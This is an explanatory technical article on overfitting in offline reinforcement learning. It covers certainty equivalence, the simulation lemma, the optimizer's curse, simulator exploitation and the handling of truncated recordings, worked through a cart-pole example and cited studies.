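# Overfitting in batch reinforcement learning from short rollouts and inaccurate simulators

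## Learning a policy from a fixed batch of trajectories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions, usually by trial and error. In batch reinforcement learning, now usually called offline reinforcement learning, the program cannot experiment. It has to learn a policy, or way of choosing actions, from a fixed set of trajectories, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards. This is attractive when experiments are dangerous or expensive. Hospitals, for example, have long records of treatments and outcomes, but clinicians would not let a partly trained program experiment on patients. However, a policy can score very well on the trajectories, or in a simulator, and then do badly in the real environment.

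A convenient small example is balancing a pole hinged on top of a cart by moving the cart left and right along a track. In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a widely used simulated version, every step earns a reward of 1. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two actions are pushing the cart left and pushing it right.

### States, policies and values

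The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor and the transition dynamics. The transition dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ when the current state is s and the action is a. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. The cart's state therefore has to include the velocities, because a pole leaning 3 degrees could be swinging back up or falling.

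A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. "Push towards the side where the pole leans" is a policy for the cart, though not a very good one, since it ignores the velocities. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each weighted by how far off it is:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a policy that never lets the pole fall earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that if a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking 2 seconds ahead.

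The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. Anyone who knew the Q-values of the best policy could act perfectly by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The Bellman update, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, is the usual way of finding them. It looks one step ahead:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

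The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. Suppose the pole leans slightly to the right and the current estimate for a push to the right is 60. The push earns a reward of 1 and always leads to a state where the current estimates are 64 for a push to the left and 70 for a push to the right. The new estimate is then 1 + 0.99 × 70 = 70.3. The 70 stands in for all later rewards, so there is no need to follow the pole for another hundred steps. Updating one value estimate from another is called bootstrapping. Since the 70 is itself an estimate, any error in it carries over into the 70.3.

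When the dynamics are known, the errors shrink toward zero with repeated updates. Chen and colleagues give the standard result that each round of updates over all states and actions multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, the largest error falls to at most 37% of its initial size after 100 rounds and to under 1% after 500. But this guarantee requires the true transition probabilities and an update for every action in every state, and a batch of trajectories provides neither.

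### The batch and the behaviour policy

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the batch problem as follows. The learning algorithm receives a static set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It cannot collect more. It must return the policy that earns the highest return when someone actually uses it in the environment. (They prefer "offline" to the older "batch" because a batch can also mean a portion of data that an algorithm processes in one go.)

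The behaviour policy is whatever produced the actions in the data. It may be a mixture of several people or programs, and often nobody can write it down. In the hospital it is the combined habits of the physicians, and for the cart it might be a skilled operator who rarely lets the pole lean.

The Bellman update can use recorded transitions directly. The algorithm replaces the sum over possible next states with the observed next state, so the target becomes r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). Levine and colleagues note that ordinary Q-learning, which learns Q-values from such targets, becomes a batch method once its memory contains the dataset and it collects no more data. It may not work well, however. A policy must act differently from the behaviour policy to improve on it, so the algorithm has to estimate what would have happened if the operator had acted otherwise. Ordinary supervised learning does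 not require this, because its test cases resemble its training cases.

Trajectories end by either termination or truncation, and the update must treat the two differently. Termination ends an episode because no further reward is possible. In *Cart Pole*, this happens when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre. Truncation only stops the recording or the rollout. *Cart Pole* truncates an episode at 500 steps, even if the pole is still upright. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes the software library that includes *Cart Pole*, explains that the value of the future is 0 after termination, whereas after truncation the estimated value of the last state stays in the target because the episode could have continued.

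In the example above, a push after which the pole falls has a target of 1, while a push after which the recording happens to stop keeps its target of 70.3. An algorithm that confuses the two would learn that a well-balanced pole is worth almost nothing. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call this a common mistake. With the correct rule, they trained a simulated hopping robot on episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million. Their robot could keep gathering fresh data, which a batch method cannot, so the result does not make short recordings harmless. It does show that a time limit is not fatal in itself. (Some tasks really do end at a fixed time. There the limit counts as an ending, and Pardo and colleagues argue that the state should include the time remaining.)

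### Three sources of trajectories

Recorded episodes come from the real environment, so every transition in them happened, apart from faults in the sensors or the logging. But they cover only the actions the behaviour policy took, and only until recording stopped.

A hand-built simulator generates rollouts from equations and constants that an engineer wrote down, such as the laws of motion, the mass of the cart and the length of the pole. It adds knowledge from outside the batch and can simulate any action from any state. Chen and colleagues analyse an ideal version, the generative model, which returns a sample from the true dynamics for any state and action. A real simulator also accepts any state and action, but its samples may not follow the true dynamics. For example, if the engineer left out wheel slip, the wheels will never slip in its rollouts.

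Simulated rollouts can also come from a dynamics model, which is a simulator fitted to the batch. Levine and colleagues cite Dyna, a 1991 algorithm that uses the model to predict one step ahead from states already seen, then runs Q-learning on both the predicted and the real transitions. Later methods roll the model forward for many steps.

Rollouts from a learned model add no new facts about the environment, however many are generated. Everything in them comes from the batch, the assumptions built into the form of the model, or random numbers. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) accordingly describes planning as using more computation without additional data. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) makes the point by comparing a learned model with storing and replaying the transitions. The stored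 transitions are already "essentially a perfect model of the world" as far as anyone has observed it.

Young and colleagues work out when a learned model's ability to generalise helps. They consider deterministic environments with a fixed reward function and ask which Q-functions remain possible after seeing a dataset. One approach keeps every Q-function that satisfies the Bellman equation on the recorded transitions. The other keeps only the optimal Q-functions of models consistent with the data. The second set is never larger than the first and is sometimes smaller. If the class of models is a plain table, in which any state and action may lead anywhere, the two sets are identical and learning a model gives no advantage. The benefit comes entirely from structure in the model class, which lets what happens in one part of the environment be informative about another.

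A small experiment in the same paper illustrates this with the task of reaching the corner of a 3-by-3 maze. Every dataset contained all transitions from mazes with a single wall, plus a varying amount of data from the test mazes, which had two walls. When the test-maze data covered only the path to the goal, Q-learning on the stored transitions failed, while Q-learning on rollouts from a neural-network model succeeded. The model had in effect learned that a move depends only on the current cell and on whether a wall blocks the next cell. When the data covered only moves from the cell farthest from the goal, 10-step rollouts still succeeded and one-step rollouts failed. With no data from the test mazes, every method failed. The rollouts helped because the regularity the model had learned was true of the mazes, but transitions generated from a false regularity would have had the same format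 and looked just as convincing.

### Certainty equivalence and policy overfitting

The simplest way to use an estimated model is to believe it. Certainty equivalence means estimating the dynamics from the data and then computing the policy that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, the idea goes back to the dynamic programming literature of the 1950s. With finitely many states the estimate is a matter of counting:

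P̂(s′ | s, a) = (number of times a in s led to s′) / (number of times a was tried in s)

If the records contain ten pushes to the right from a certain state and the pole fell after one of them, the estimated probability of a fall is 0.1. If they contain no such push, the formula gives 0/0 and the estimate needs a convention. Chen and colleagues assign equal probability to every state, only so that the estimates still form a probability distribution.

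The textbook reports that certainty equivalence is typically quite competitive as a baseline, and Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, prove that in some settings no method can need substantially fewer samples in the worst case. However, their analysis assumes that the algorithm samples every action in every state equally often, so the counts all become reliable together. In a batch, the behaviour policy determines how often each action appears, so some counts may be tiny.

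Suppose, to simplify the cart drastically, that there is one state, "upright", and a choice between gentle and firm pushes. In reality a gentle push drops the pole 2% of the time and a firm push 10% of the time. The batch contains 100 gentle pushes with 2 falls, and 4 firm pushes with none. (Four firm pushes in a row go well about two times in three, so this is an ordinary batch.) If each push drops the pole with probability p, the Bellman equation gives a policy that always makes that push the value 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). With γ = 0.99 the results are:

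| Policy | Estimated return | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| Always push gently | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Always push firmly | 100 | 9.2 |

Certainty equivalence selects the firm pushes. The policy promises a return of 100 and delivers 9.2.

This is policy overfitting, which means choosing a policy for features of the data or simulator that the real environment lacks, so that its real return is lower than its estimated return. The gap between the chosen policy's estimated and real returns, here 90.8, measures the overfitting. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "planner overfitting" and compare it to overfitting in supervised learning, where a very flexible model fits sparse training data closely but predicts new data badly. Policy overfitting is more specifically called simulator exploitation when the policy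 earns its simulated reward from a simulator's errors. The gap differs from the loss relative to the best available policy, which in the example is only 33.6 − 9.2 = 24.4. A mediocre policy has no gap if its estimated return is accurate.

The real return in this definition is the return in the environment that the data came from, or that the simulator was meant to copy. A policy can also fail because someone moves it to a different environment, such as a cart with a longer pole. Murphy separates generalisation across the states of one Markov decision process from generalisation across several, as when a video game generates a new level for each episode. What follows mainly concerns failure in the same environment, which is in a way more troubling because it can occur without any change in the world.

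Two problems cause it, missing experience and wrong experience. The skilled operator never let the pole lean 10 degrees, so the records cannot show which push would rescue it from there, and any value that an algorithm assigns to such a push is a guess. The error in these guesses is known as extrapolation error. Wrong experience can come from a simulator that omits wheel slip. It will generate any number of rescues from 10 degrees, but some of them would fail on the real track. A learned model can turn the first problem into the second because it predicts a next state even for leans that the operator never allowed.

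## Why the policy that looks best on estimated dynamics is overrated

Four lucky pushes were enough to make the firm policy look perfect. Even a much smaller error, of one percentage point in the transition probabilities, can double a policy's estimated value when γ = 0.99. An algorithm that compares many policies tends to pick one whose estimated value is too high by chance.

### From transition errors to value errors

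The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, bounds the difference between a single fixed policy's real value and its value on the estimated dynamics. It measures the error in a transition by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a push really drops the pole 2% of the time and the model's estimate is 3%, the distance is 0.01.

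Suppose that this distance is at most ε in every state, and that the rewards are known and lie between 0 and Rmax. Let V(s) be the policy's real value from state s and V̂(s) its value on the estimated dynamics. With the policy's own action filled in, both satisfy a Bellman equation:

V(s) = r(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting the second from the first, and adding and subtracting γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s) V(s′), gives

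V(s) − V̂(s) = γ · Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V(s′) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the effect of sending some probability to the wrong next states. At most ε of the probability is in the wrong place. Moving it can change the value by at most Rmax/(1−γ), the difference between earning the full reward forever and earning nothing. The second sum is an average of the value errors at the next state, so it cannot exceed the largest value error in any state, Δ. Therefore

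Δ ≤ γ · ε · Rmax/(1−γ) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ γ · ε · Rmax/(1−γ)²

One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects how much value a single misdirected step can lose, and the other reflects the number of steps on which this can happen. If ε = 0.01 and Rmax = 1, then with γ = 0.9 the value is off by at most 0.9 out of a maximum of 10, which is tolerable. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 out of a maximum of 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

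Part of this looseness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion charges a fresh 1% at every step, as if probability that had already gone astray could go astray again. After 100 steps the charges add up to the whole distribution. In fact the real and estimated distributions over states must still overlap by at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Keeping track of the overlap leads to a smaller bound:

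Δ ≤ Rmax/(1−γ) − Rmax/(1−γ(1−ε))

For ε = 0.01, this is 0.83 out of 10 when γ = 0.9, which is hardly an improvement, and about 50 out of 100 when γ = 0.99.

The bound can't be improved without extra assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give a two-state example that attains it. In the cart version of that example, the pole never falls in the simulator, but in reality it falls on 1% of steps, and the policy earns nothing after a fall. The simulated value is 100 and the real value is 50.3. The example with firm pushes also attains the bound. Its estimate was off by 10 percentage points (ε = 0.1), and the formula gives exactly the gap of 90.8. Tasks in which one failure ends all future reward are therefore about as sensitive to transition errors as a task can be.

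The lemma also limits the loss from choosing the policy that is best on the estimated dynamics. That policy may be overrated and the truly best one underrated, so the loss is at most the sum of the two errors. Lobel and Parr's bound then allows a loss of about 1.7 out of 10 with γ = 0.9, and of nearly all of the possible value with γ = 0.99.

These are worst cases. For a policy fixed in advance, errors in different transitions would partly cancel, and the real value would often be much closer to the estimate. Choosing the policy by its estimate removes much of this cancellation.

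### Choosing the highest estimate

Suppose 1,000 policies all have a true value of 50, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. But the highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, according to an approximation in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The policy that looks best therefore has an expected estimate of about 66, even though its true value is 50.

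| Policies compared | Highest estimate, on average | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 53 | 50 |
| 10 | 58 | 50 |
| 100 | 63 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 74 | 50 |

The overestimate rises quickly at first and then slowly. Bounds on it accordingly grow with the size of the policy class.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name in the field of decision analysis. A short proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, shows that it needs neither normal distributions nor equally good alternatives. Let c be the policy with the highest estimate and b the policy that is really best. Then

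estimate(c) − value(c) ≥ estimate(c) − value(b) ≥ estimate(b) − value(b)

The first step holds because no policy has a higher real value than b, and the second holds because no policy has a higher estimate than c. If the estimates are unbiased, the last difference is zero on average, so the first difference is at least zero on average.

Equal true values are the worst case for the size of the overestimate. With three equally good alternatives, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, this falls to 0.54, and the truly best alternative wins 73% of the time. (These are the figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*; the original paper had 0.22 instead of 0.54.)

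Choosing the wrong policy does no harm when all the policies are equally good, but it can when some estimates are noisier than others, as they are in a batch with uneven coverage. Suppose that 500 policies have a true value of 50 and stay close to the behaviour policy, so their errors have a standard deviation of only 1. Another 500 have a true value of 45, and the data hardly cover them, so their errors have a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate is expected to be about 53 in the first group and about 75 in the second, so the algorithm will nearly always choose a policy from the worse group. The firm pushes were chosen for the same reason, since their estimate came from four trials rather than a hundred.

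So far we have assumed independent errors, which is unrealistic for policies evaluated on the same estimated dynamics. Two policies that differ in a single rarely visited state share almost all their errors. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good alternatives, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If they always agree, it is too high only half the time, and the average overestimate disappears. Negative correlation increases the overestimate. For instance, an error in the estimated slope of the cart's track would make pushes one way look better and pushes the other way look worse, and the algorithm would pick the direction that looked better.

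Suppose that an error shared by all of the 1,000 policies accounts for three quarters of the variance of their errors. The individual errors then have a standard deviation of 2.5, and the highest estimate averages about 58 instead of 66. The shared error does not affect which policy has the highest estimate, but it can make every estimate in a batch too high or too low, and comparing the policies with one another will not reveal it.

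### Sampling error and systematic error

The errors in these examples are sampling errors, which average out to zero over many hypothetical batches and shrink with more real data. If the estimated chance of a fall from a gentle push stays at 2%, a batch with 4 firm pushes has a 66% chance of recording no falls from them, and so of making them look better than gentle ones. With 40 firm pushes, that chance is 1.5%. The standard error of an estimated probability shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as much data about the same action in the same state, and more gentle pushes would not improve the estimate for firm ones.

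Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, observed a similar decline when they limited the number of random seeds, which determined the starting states and goals in training. On Acrobot, where the policy has to swing up a two-link arm, overfitting largely disappeared with about 10 seeds. A simulated arm throwing a ball into a box needed about 5. When they put five boxes in random places and named one as the target, even 100 seeds left a gap between training and test returns. Unlike a batch method, their algorithms could keep collecting data from each start, but the experiments show that the amount of data needed depends strongly on how varied the task is.

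A simulator's systematic error is the same in every rollout, so running more rollouts reduces only the random error in its estimates. Suppose an engineer leaves out wheel slip, so firm pushes drop the pole 1% of the time in the simulator instead of 10%. The simulated value of firm pushes is then 50.3, well above the 33.6 for gentle pushes, but their real value is still 9.2. Going from a hundred rollouts to a million makes the estimate of 50.3 much more precise but brings it no closer to 9.2. Real recordings of firm pushes would reveal the discrepancy, and they could also be used to correct it if the simulator had a setting for wheel slip.

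Learned models can also have systematic errors, even with unlimited real data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, distinguish two causes. A misspecified model, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, stays wrong however much data it gets. A flexible model can have the right form but needs regularisation, which limits how much it fits noise and typically pulls its estimates towards zero where data are scarce. The resulting bias may be small on data like the old policy's and large on the cases that a new policy brings about.

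A common safeguard is sample splitting, in which an analyst chooses the policy with a model fitted to one half of the data and evaluates it with a second model fitted to the other half. This works against sampling error. In the example with 1,000 policies, an independent estimate of the winner would average 50 instead of 66. But sample splitting does not work against systematic error, because both models have the same error. Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which the spurious gain is arbitrarily large even though the model is accurate on held-out data, the historical decisions were random and the analyst split the sample.

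They also studied the problem in assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. They built synthetic data that resembled the real setting, except that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard evaluation still produced an estimated gain of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem, which relied on similar evaluations, ranged from 22% to 75%. An evaluation that can produce an estimate of 60% when the true gain is zero provides little evidence either way, so the published gains may still be partly or wholly real. One of the teams has since developed estimates that do not depend on a predictive model. Of the 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues collected from the journal *Management Science*, 53 relied on model-based evaluation. Most of these papers dealt with single decisions. In a sequential problem, the simulation lemma's second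 factor of 1/(1−γ) further increases the error bound.

### Why good average prediction does not protect a policy

Developers usually fit a dynamics model by minimising its average prediction error on recorded transitions. A low average suggests that the model is accurate under the behaviour policy, which generated those transitions. The chosen policy will visit other states, or the same states in different proportions, so the model may be less accurate under that policy.

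A version of the simulation lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) makes this precise. It replaces the largest transition error, ε, with an average error and introduces an extra factor of 2. The average is over the states and actions that the policy being evaluated visits in the model, and the average error over the dataset does not appear in the bound.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses a small navigation task to show how much a model's average error on the data can differ from its average error on the steps a policy takes. A wall with one narrow gap divides a plane, and a strong wind blows downwards in front of the gap and inside it. Every route to the goal leads through the gap, but data from random movements rarely include it, so a model can predict nearly all of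 the data well and still miss the wind. Suppose the windy region accounts for 0.1% of the recorded steps, and the model is completely wrong there and perfect elsewhere. Its average error is then 0.001 on the data, but 0.1 for a policy that spends a tenth of its steps in the windy region.

Dann and colleagues measured a milder version of this on five simulated control tasks, where the training data had too few examples from difficult regions such as ground contacts and joint limits. On a pendulum, the ordinary model's prediction error was 0.055 over the whole state space and 0.178 in the difficult regions. On a running robot, the two errors were almost the same. So a low average error can hide a large local one, though it doesn't always.

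Optimising a policy on a learned model makes it likely to run into the model's errors. Suppose a model gets 10 of 1,000 transitions wrong, with 5 errors making an action look too good and 5 making one look too bad. The optimised policy avoids the actions that look too bad, so at most it misses an opportunity. It uses the actions that look too good, and does so repeatedly if the dynamics allow a return to the same state. The errors average zero over the model, but the ones the policy encounters are overestimates. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) observes that this can happen even when a model is highly accurate on its training data.

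Average prediction error can also be too strict, because it counts errors that don't affect the reward. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A model that ignores the static predicts the scene badly but estimates the value of every policy perfectly. Average prediction error is a poor guide to how well a model estimates value, whether the error is high or low.

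### Simulator exploitation in practice

Roboticists have long known that policies which succeed in simulation often fail on the machine. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, link this "reality gap" to selection. They consider a designer who does not know the exact masses, friction coefficients and delays, draws n sets of them at random, and looks for the policy with the highest average return over the n resulting simulators. The simulation optimization bias is the expected value of that highest average minus the return of the best policy over the whole distribution of simulators:

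bias = E[ max over policies of the average return in n simulators ] − max over policies of the expected return

The bias is never negative, for much the same reason as in the optimizer's curse. For any draw of simulators, the selected policy's average return is at least as high as that of the truly best policy, whose average is correct in expectation. Muratore and colleagues also show that the bias does not increase, on average, as n grows.

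The policy overfitting gap is the bias plus the loss from choosing the wrong policy. For the single batch with the firm pushes, the two parts are 66.4 (the estimate minus the best real return) and 24.4.

Muratore and colleagues tested policies on a real motorised plate that has to keep a ball at its centre and a real cart that has to balance a pole. They trained some policies in a single simulator with the manufacturer's values for the physical constants. These policies solved both tasks in simulation. On the real plate, they failed in all but 2 trials, with 40 trials per policy from eight starting positions. On the real cart, a separate controller swung the pole up, and the learned policy failed to keep it up for 8 seconds in all 10 trials. Policies trained on many randomly varied simulators usually transferred without further training, so the tasks were not too hard for a learned policy.

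The cause of this result is less certain. For the plate, Muratore and colleagues suspect an inaccurate value for viscous friction, to which the policy was sensitive in simulation. For the cart, they suspect effects that the simulator left out, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. They did not retrain the policies with corrected values, so the trials do not show whether the policies exploited the simulator or were just fragile. The worn gear also illustrates a limit of averaging over simulators. The mathematics assumes that the real machine belongs to the distribution from which the designer draws simulators, and drawing more of them cannot add an effect that none of them can represent.

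A similar problem arises with learned simulators. Dann and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to collect a million steps in each of four control tasks, then fitted a neural-network simulator to the data by maximum likelihood, the usual criterion of predictive accuracy. They trained a new policy entirely in the learned simulator and measured its return in the original environment, which was itself a physics simulation. The new policy balanced a pole that was already upright, but failed to achieve meaningful returns on the other three tasks, which were swinging the pole up, controlling a pendulum and reaching a target with an arm.

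The same policy training came close to the optimum on all four tasks in simulators that Dann and colleagues had trained against policies that exploit simulator errors, so the first set of simulators was at fault. The comparison does not show whether data collection or model fitting mattered more, because the two sets of simulators differed in both. A million steps is also far more than many batches contain, so having a large dataset does not guarantee that this kind of failure will be avoided.

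Selection continues after training, when developers compare algorithms and settings by their simulated returns and keep the best. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested this practice by training policies in standard simulated control tasks, then evaluating them with added noise or different physical parameters, such as a robot's mass. The algorithms that did best in training were often the wrong choice for the altered conditions.

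## What short recorded episodes leave out

Recorded episodes are free of a simulator's errors, but a short recording ends before most of a policy's consequences appear. Suppose every recording of the cart starts at the centre of the track with the pole nearly upright, and lasts 10 steps. With γ = 0.99, the first 10 steps contribute only 9.6% of the value of keeping the pole up forever, and the rest comes from steps that no recording contains.

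The steps after a recording ends can also differ from the recorded ones. A policy that lets the cart drift by 0.01 units per step moves it only 0.1 units in a 10-step recording, but after 240 steps the cart reaches the 2.4-unit limit and the episode ends. A thousand more recordings of the same kind would add ten thousand transitions near the centre of the track and none near the limit.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the resulting loss has no upper limit. A greedy action earns immediate rewards but sets a flag, and just after the recorded segments end, the flag sends the episode into a trap with a penalty of M. The greedy policy scores highest on segments of H steps, but its true return is H + 1 − M, which is −989 for 10-step segments and a penalty of 1,000. Adding up the observed rewards differently would not help,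 because the segments don't include the penalty.

Starting recordings in many different places helps, and Pardo and colleagues recommend this when episodes are short. If some recordings start near the end of the track, the batch will include what happens there. But a task that takes 90 steps still needs at least six 16-step recordings placed end to end, and the algorithm has to work out which ones fit together.

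### Mistaking a cut for an ending

The easiest loss to avoid comes from treating truncation as termination. Suppose that the pole never falls and every step earns 1, so the true value is 100. If the recording stops after 10 steps and the data mark this as termination, the value of the first state becomes

1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹ = (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 9.6

The correct calculation adds the value of the state where the recording stopped, discounted by ten steps. That is 0.99¹⁰ × 100 = 90.4, which brings the total back to 100.

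An algorithm that bootstraps one step at a time gets nearly the same result. The same state can occur early in one recording and late in another. If one in ten of its transitions is falsely marked as an ending, its value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 × V, which gives 9.2. This is the real return of the firm pushes in the earlier example, which drop the pole 10% of the time, so false endings lower the estimate as much as real falls at the same rate.

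False endings reduce the value of long-lasting policies by the largest proportion, so they can change how policies rank. The value of gentle pushes, which drop the pole 2% of the time, falls from 33.6 to 7.9, while that of firm pushes falls from 9.2 to 5.0. If firm pushes earned 1.6 per step instead of 1, their real value would be 14.7, still less than half that of gentle pushes, but with the false endings they would rank higher, at 8.1 to 7.9.

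Pardo and colleagues saw this kind of short-sightedness in a small grid world with a reward of 50 at one goal, 20 at another, and −1 for each move. They ran Q-learning on episodes of at most 3 steps from random starting cells. When the algorithm treated the time limit as the end of the task, the policy always went to the nearer goal. When the learning target included the estimated value of the last cell, the policy went to the more valuable goal. Three-step episodes were enough here because random starts and random actions covered the whole grid.

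*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) uses the term truncation bias for a version of the same error in robotics. The evaluator assumes that an episode that ran out of time would never have reached the goal, and so underestimates the policy's performance.

When rewards are negative, treating the end of a recording as the end of the task makes states look better than they are. Many tasks give a reward of −1 for every step until the policy reaches a goal, so a state from which the policy never reaches it is worth −100. If a recording stops in that state and the data mark the stop as a true ending, all the later negative rewards are left out and the state looks almost as good as the goal.

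In *SegBench-GC*, Shams (2026) measured how splitting recordings into shorter episodes affects learning in a simulated maze. All the training runs used the same recorded transitions, but some had 35,000 random artificial cuts, affecting about 3.5% of the steps. The algorithm added up as many as eight recorded rewards before bootstrapping, stopping early if it reached a cut. Policies trained without cuts reached their goals in 50.5% of trials. With cuts, they succeeded in 39.1% of trials when the target kept the estimated value of the next state, and in 19.1% when each cut was treated as a real ending. The 19.1% is an average over three random placements of the cuts, which gave 4.8%, 20.5% and 31.9%, so where the cuts fall can matter a great deal.

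A second test used a puzzle task and another group's published algorithm, which looks 25 steps ahead. The success rates were 47.2% without cuts, 58.5% with correctly handled cuts and 0.27% with false endings. Each condition had only three training runs, and their results varied widely, so the apparent benefit of correctly handled cuts means little. The collapse with false endings occurred in all three runs. Shams also found that a one-step algorithm was unaffected, but only because it never read the artificial cut marks. A one-step algorithm that received false endings would make the error calculated above.

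### Values that the data cannot correct

Keeping the value of the last state in the target requires an estimate of that value, and the data may offer no basis for one. Suppose that a recording stops with the pole leaning 6 degrees, and no other recording contains such a lean. The update then needs a Q-value for each push from 6 degrees. A neural network will return a number for any input, including this one. (Simulated rollouts have the same problem at their last step, where it produces edge-of-reach states.)

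Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trace it to a mismatch between the data and the states and actions the current policy would visit, and list three related causes. The needed action may be absent from the data. It may appear too few times to estimate how likely each next state is. Or it may appear often enough, but the network may fit common transitions more closely than the ones that matter to the new policy.

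Even if the errors are not optimistic to begin with, taking the maximum tends to select the most overestimated action. This is the optimizer's curse again, but now it occurs in every update, and the overestimate passes back to earlier states. An overestimate of 20 in the last state of a recording raises the value of the state ten steps earlier by 18.

The effect of untried actions depends on how the algorithm stores its values. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a table converges to the best values for a model of the dynamics estimated from the batch. In that model, an untried action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If every entry starts at 0 and all rewards are positive, untried actions look bad and do no harm. If the entries start at 100, every untried action on the cart continues to look perfect.

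A neural network can do worse, because changing one value also changes its neighbours. If the network always rates some untried action in the next state 1% higher than the action it is updating, the update becomes Q ← 1 + 0.99 × 1.01 × Q. The estimate then climbs towards 10,000 in a task where no action can be worth more than 100. If the network rates the untried action 2% higher, the multiplier exceeds 1 and the estimate grows without limit.

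Fujimoto and colleagues' original experiments showed such runaway values in practice. They used a simulated one-legged hopping robot and DDPG, then a leading algorithm for continuous actions, which trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose actions that the first one rates highly. In each experiment, a "behavioural" DDPG agent controlled the robot and produced the data. A second DDPG agent learned from these data without ever controlling the robot. The three batches differed as follows:

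- **Final buffer.** The behavioural agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions, and the second agent then learned from everything it had experienced.
- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing store of transitions, but only the behavioural agent chose the actions.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent produced a million transitions of skilled hopping.

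The second agent did much worse than the behavioural agent in all three experiments, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The imitation batch contained only good hopping, yet the second agent soon started choosing actions the expert never took, because it estimated their values to be higher.

The concurrent experiment is the most informative because the two agents had the same algorithm and the same data. They differed in their initial networks and in which one controlled the robot. When the behavioural agent overrated an action, it tried the action, and the disappointing result entered the data. The second agent couldn't try the actions it overrated, so its errors went uncorrected. The two agents' performance differed greatly in every trial.

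These results are from 2019 and concern an algorithm designed to collect its own data. In the same paper, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed the batch-constrained algorithm BCQ as a remedy, and many others have followed. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) reports the same failure in Atari video games, where a policy chooses among a few buttons instead of controlling a hopping robot. With 10 million transitions from one partly trained policy, standard algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced the data. Earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that standard algorithms performed about as well as one that could play the games itself. But their batch was an agent's whole training history, 50 million steps from a long series of changing policies. The two batches differed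 in both size and variety, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

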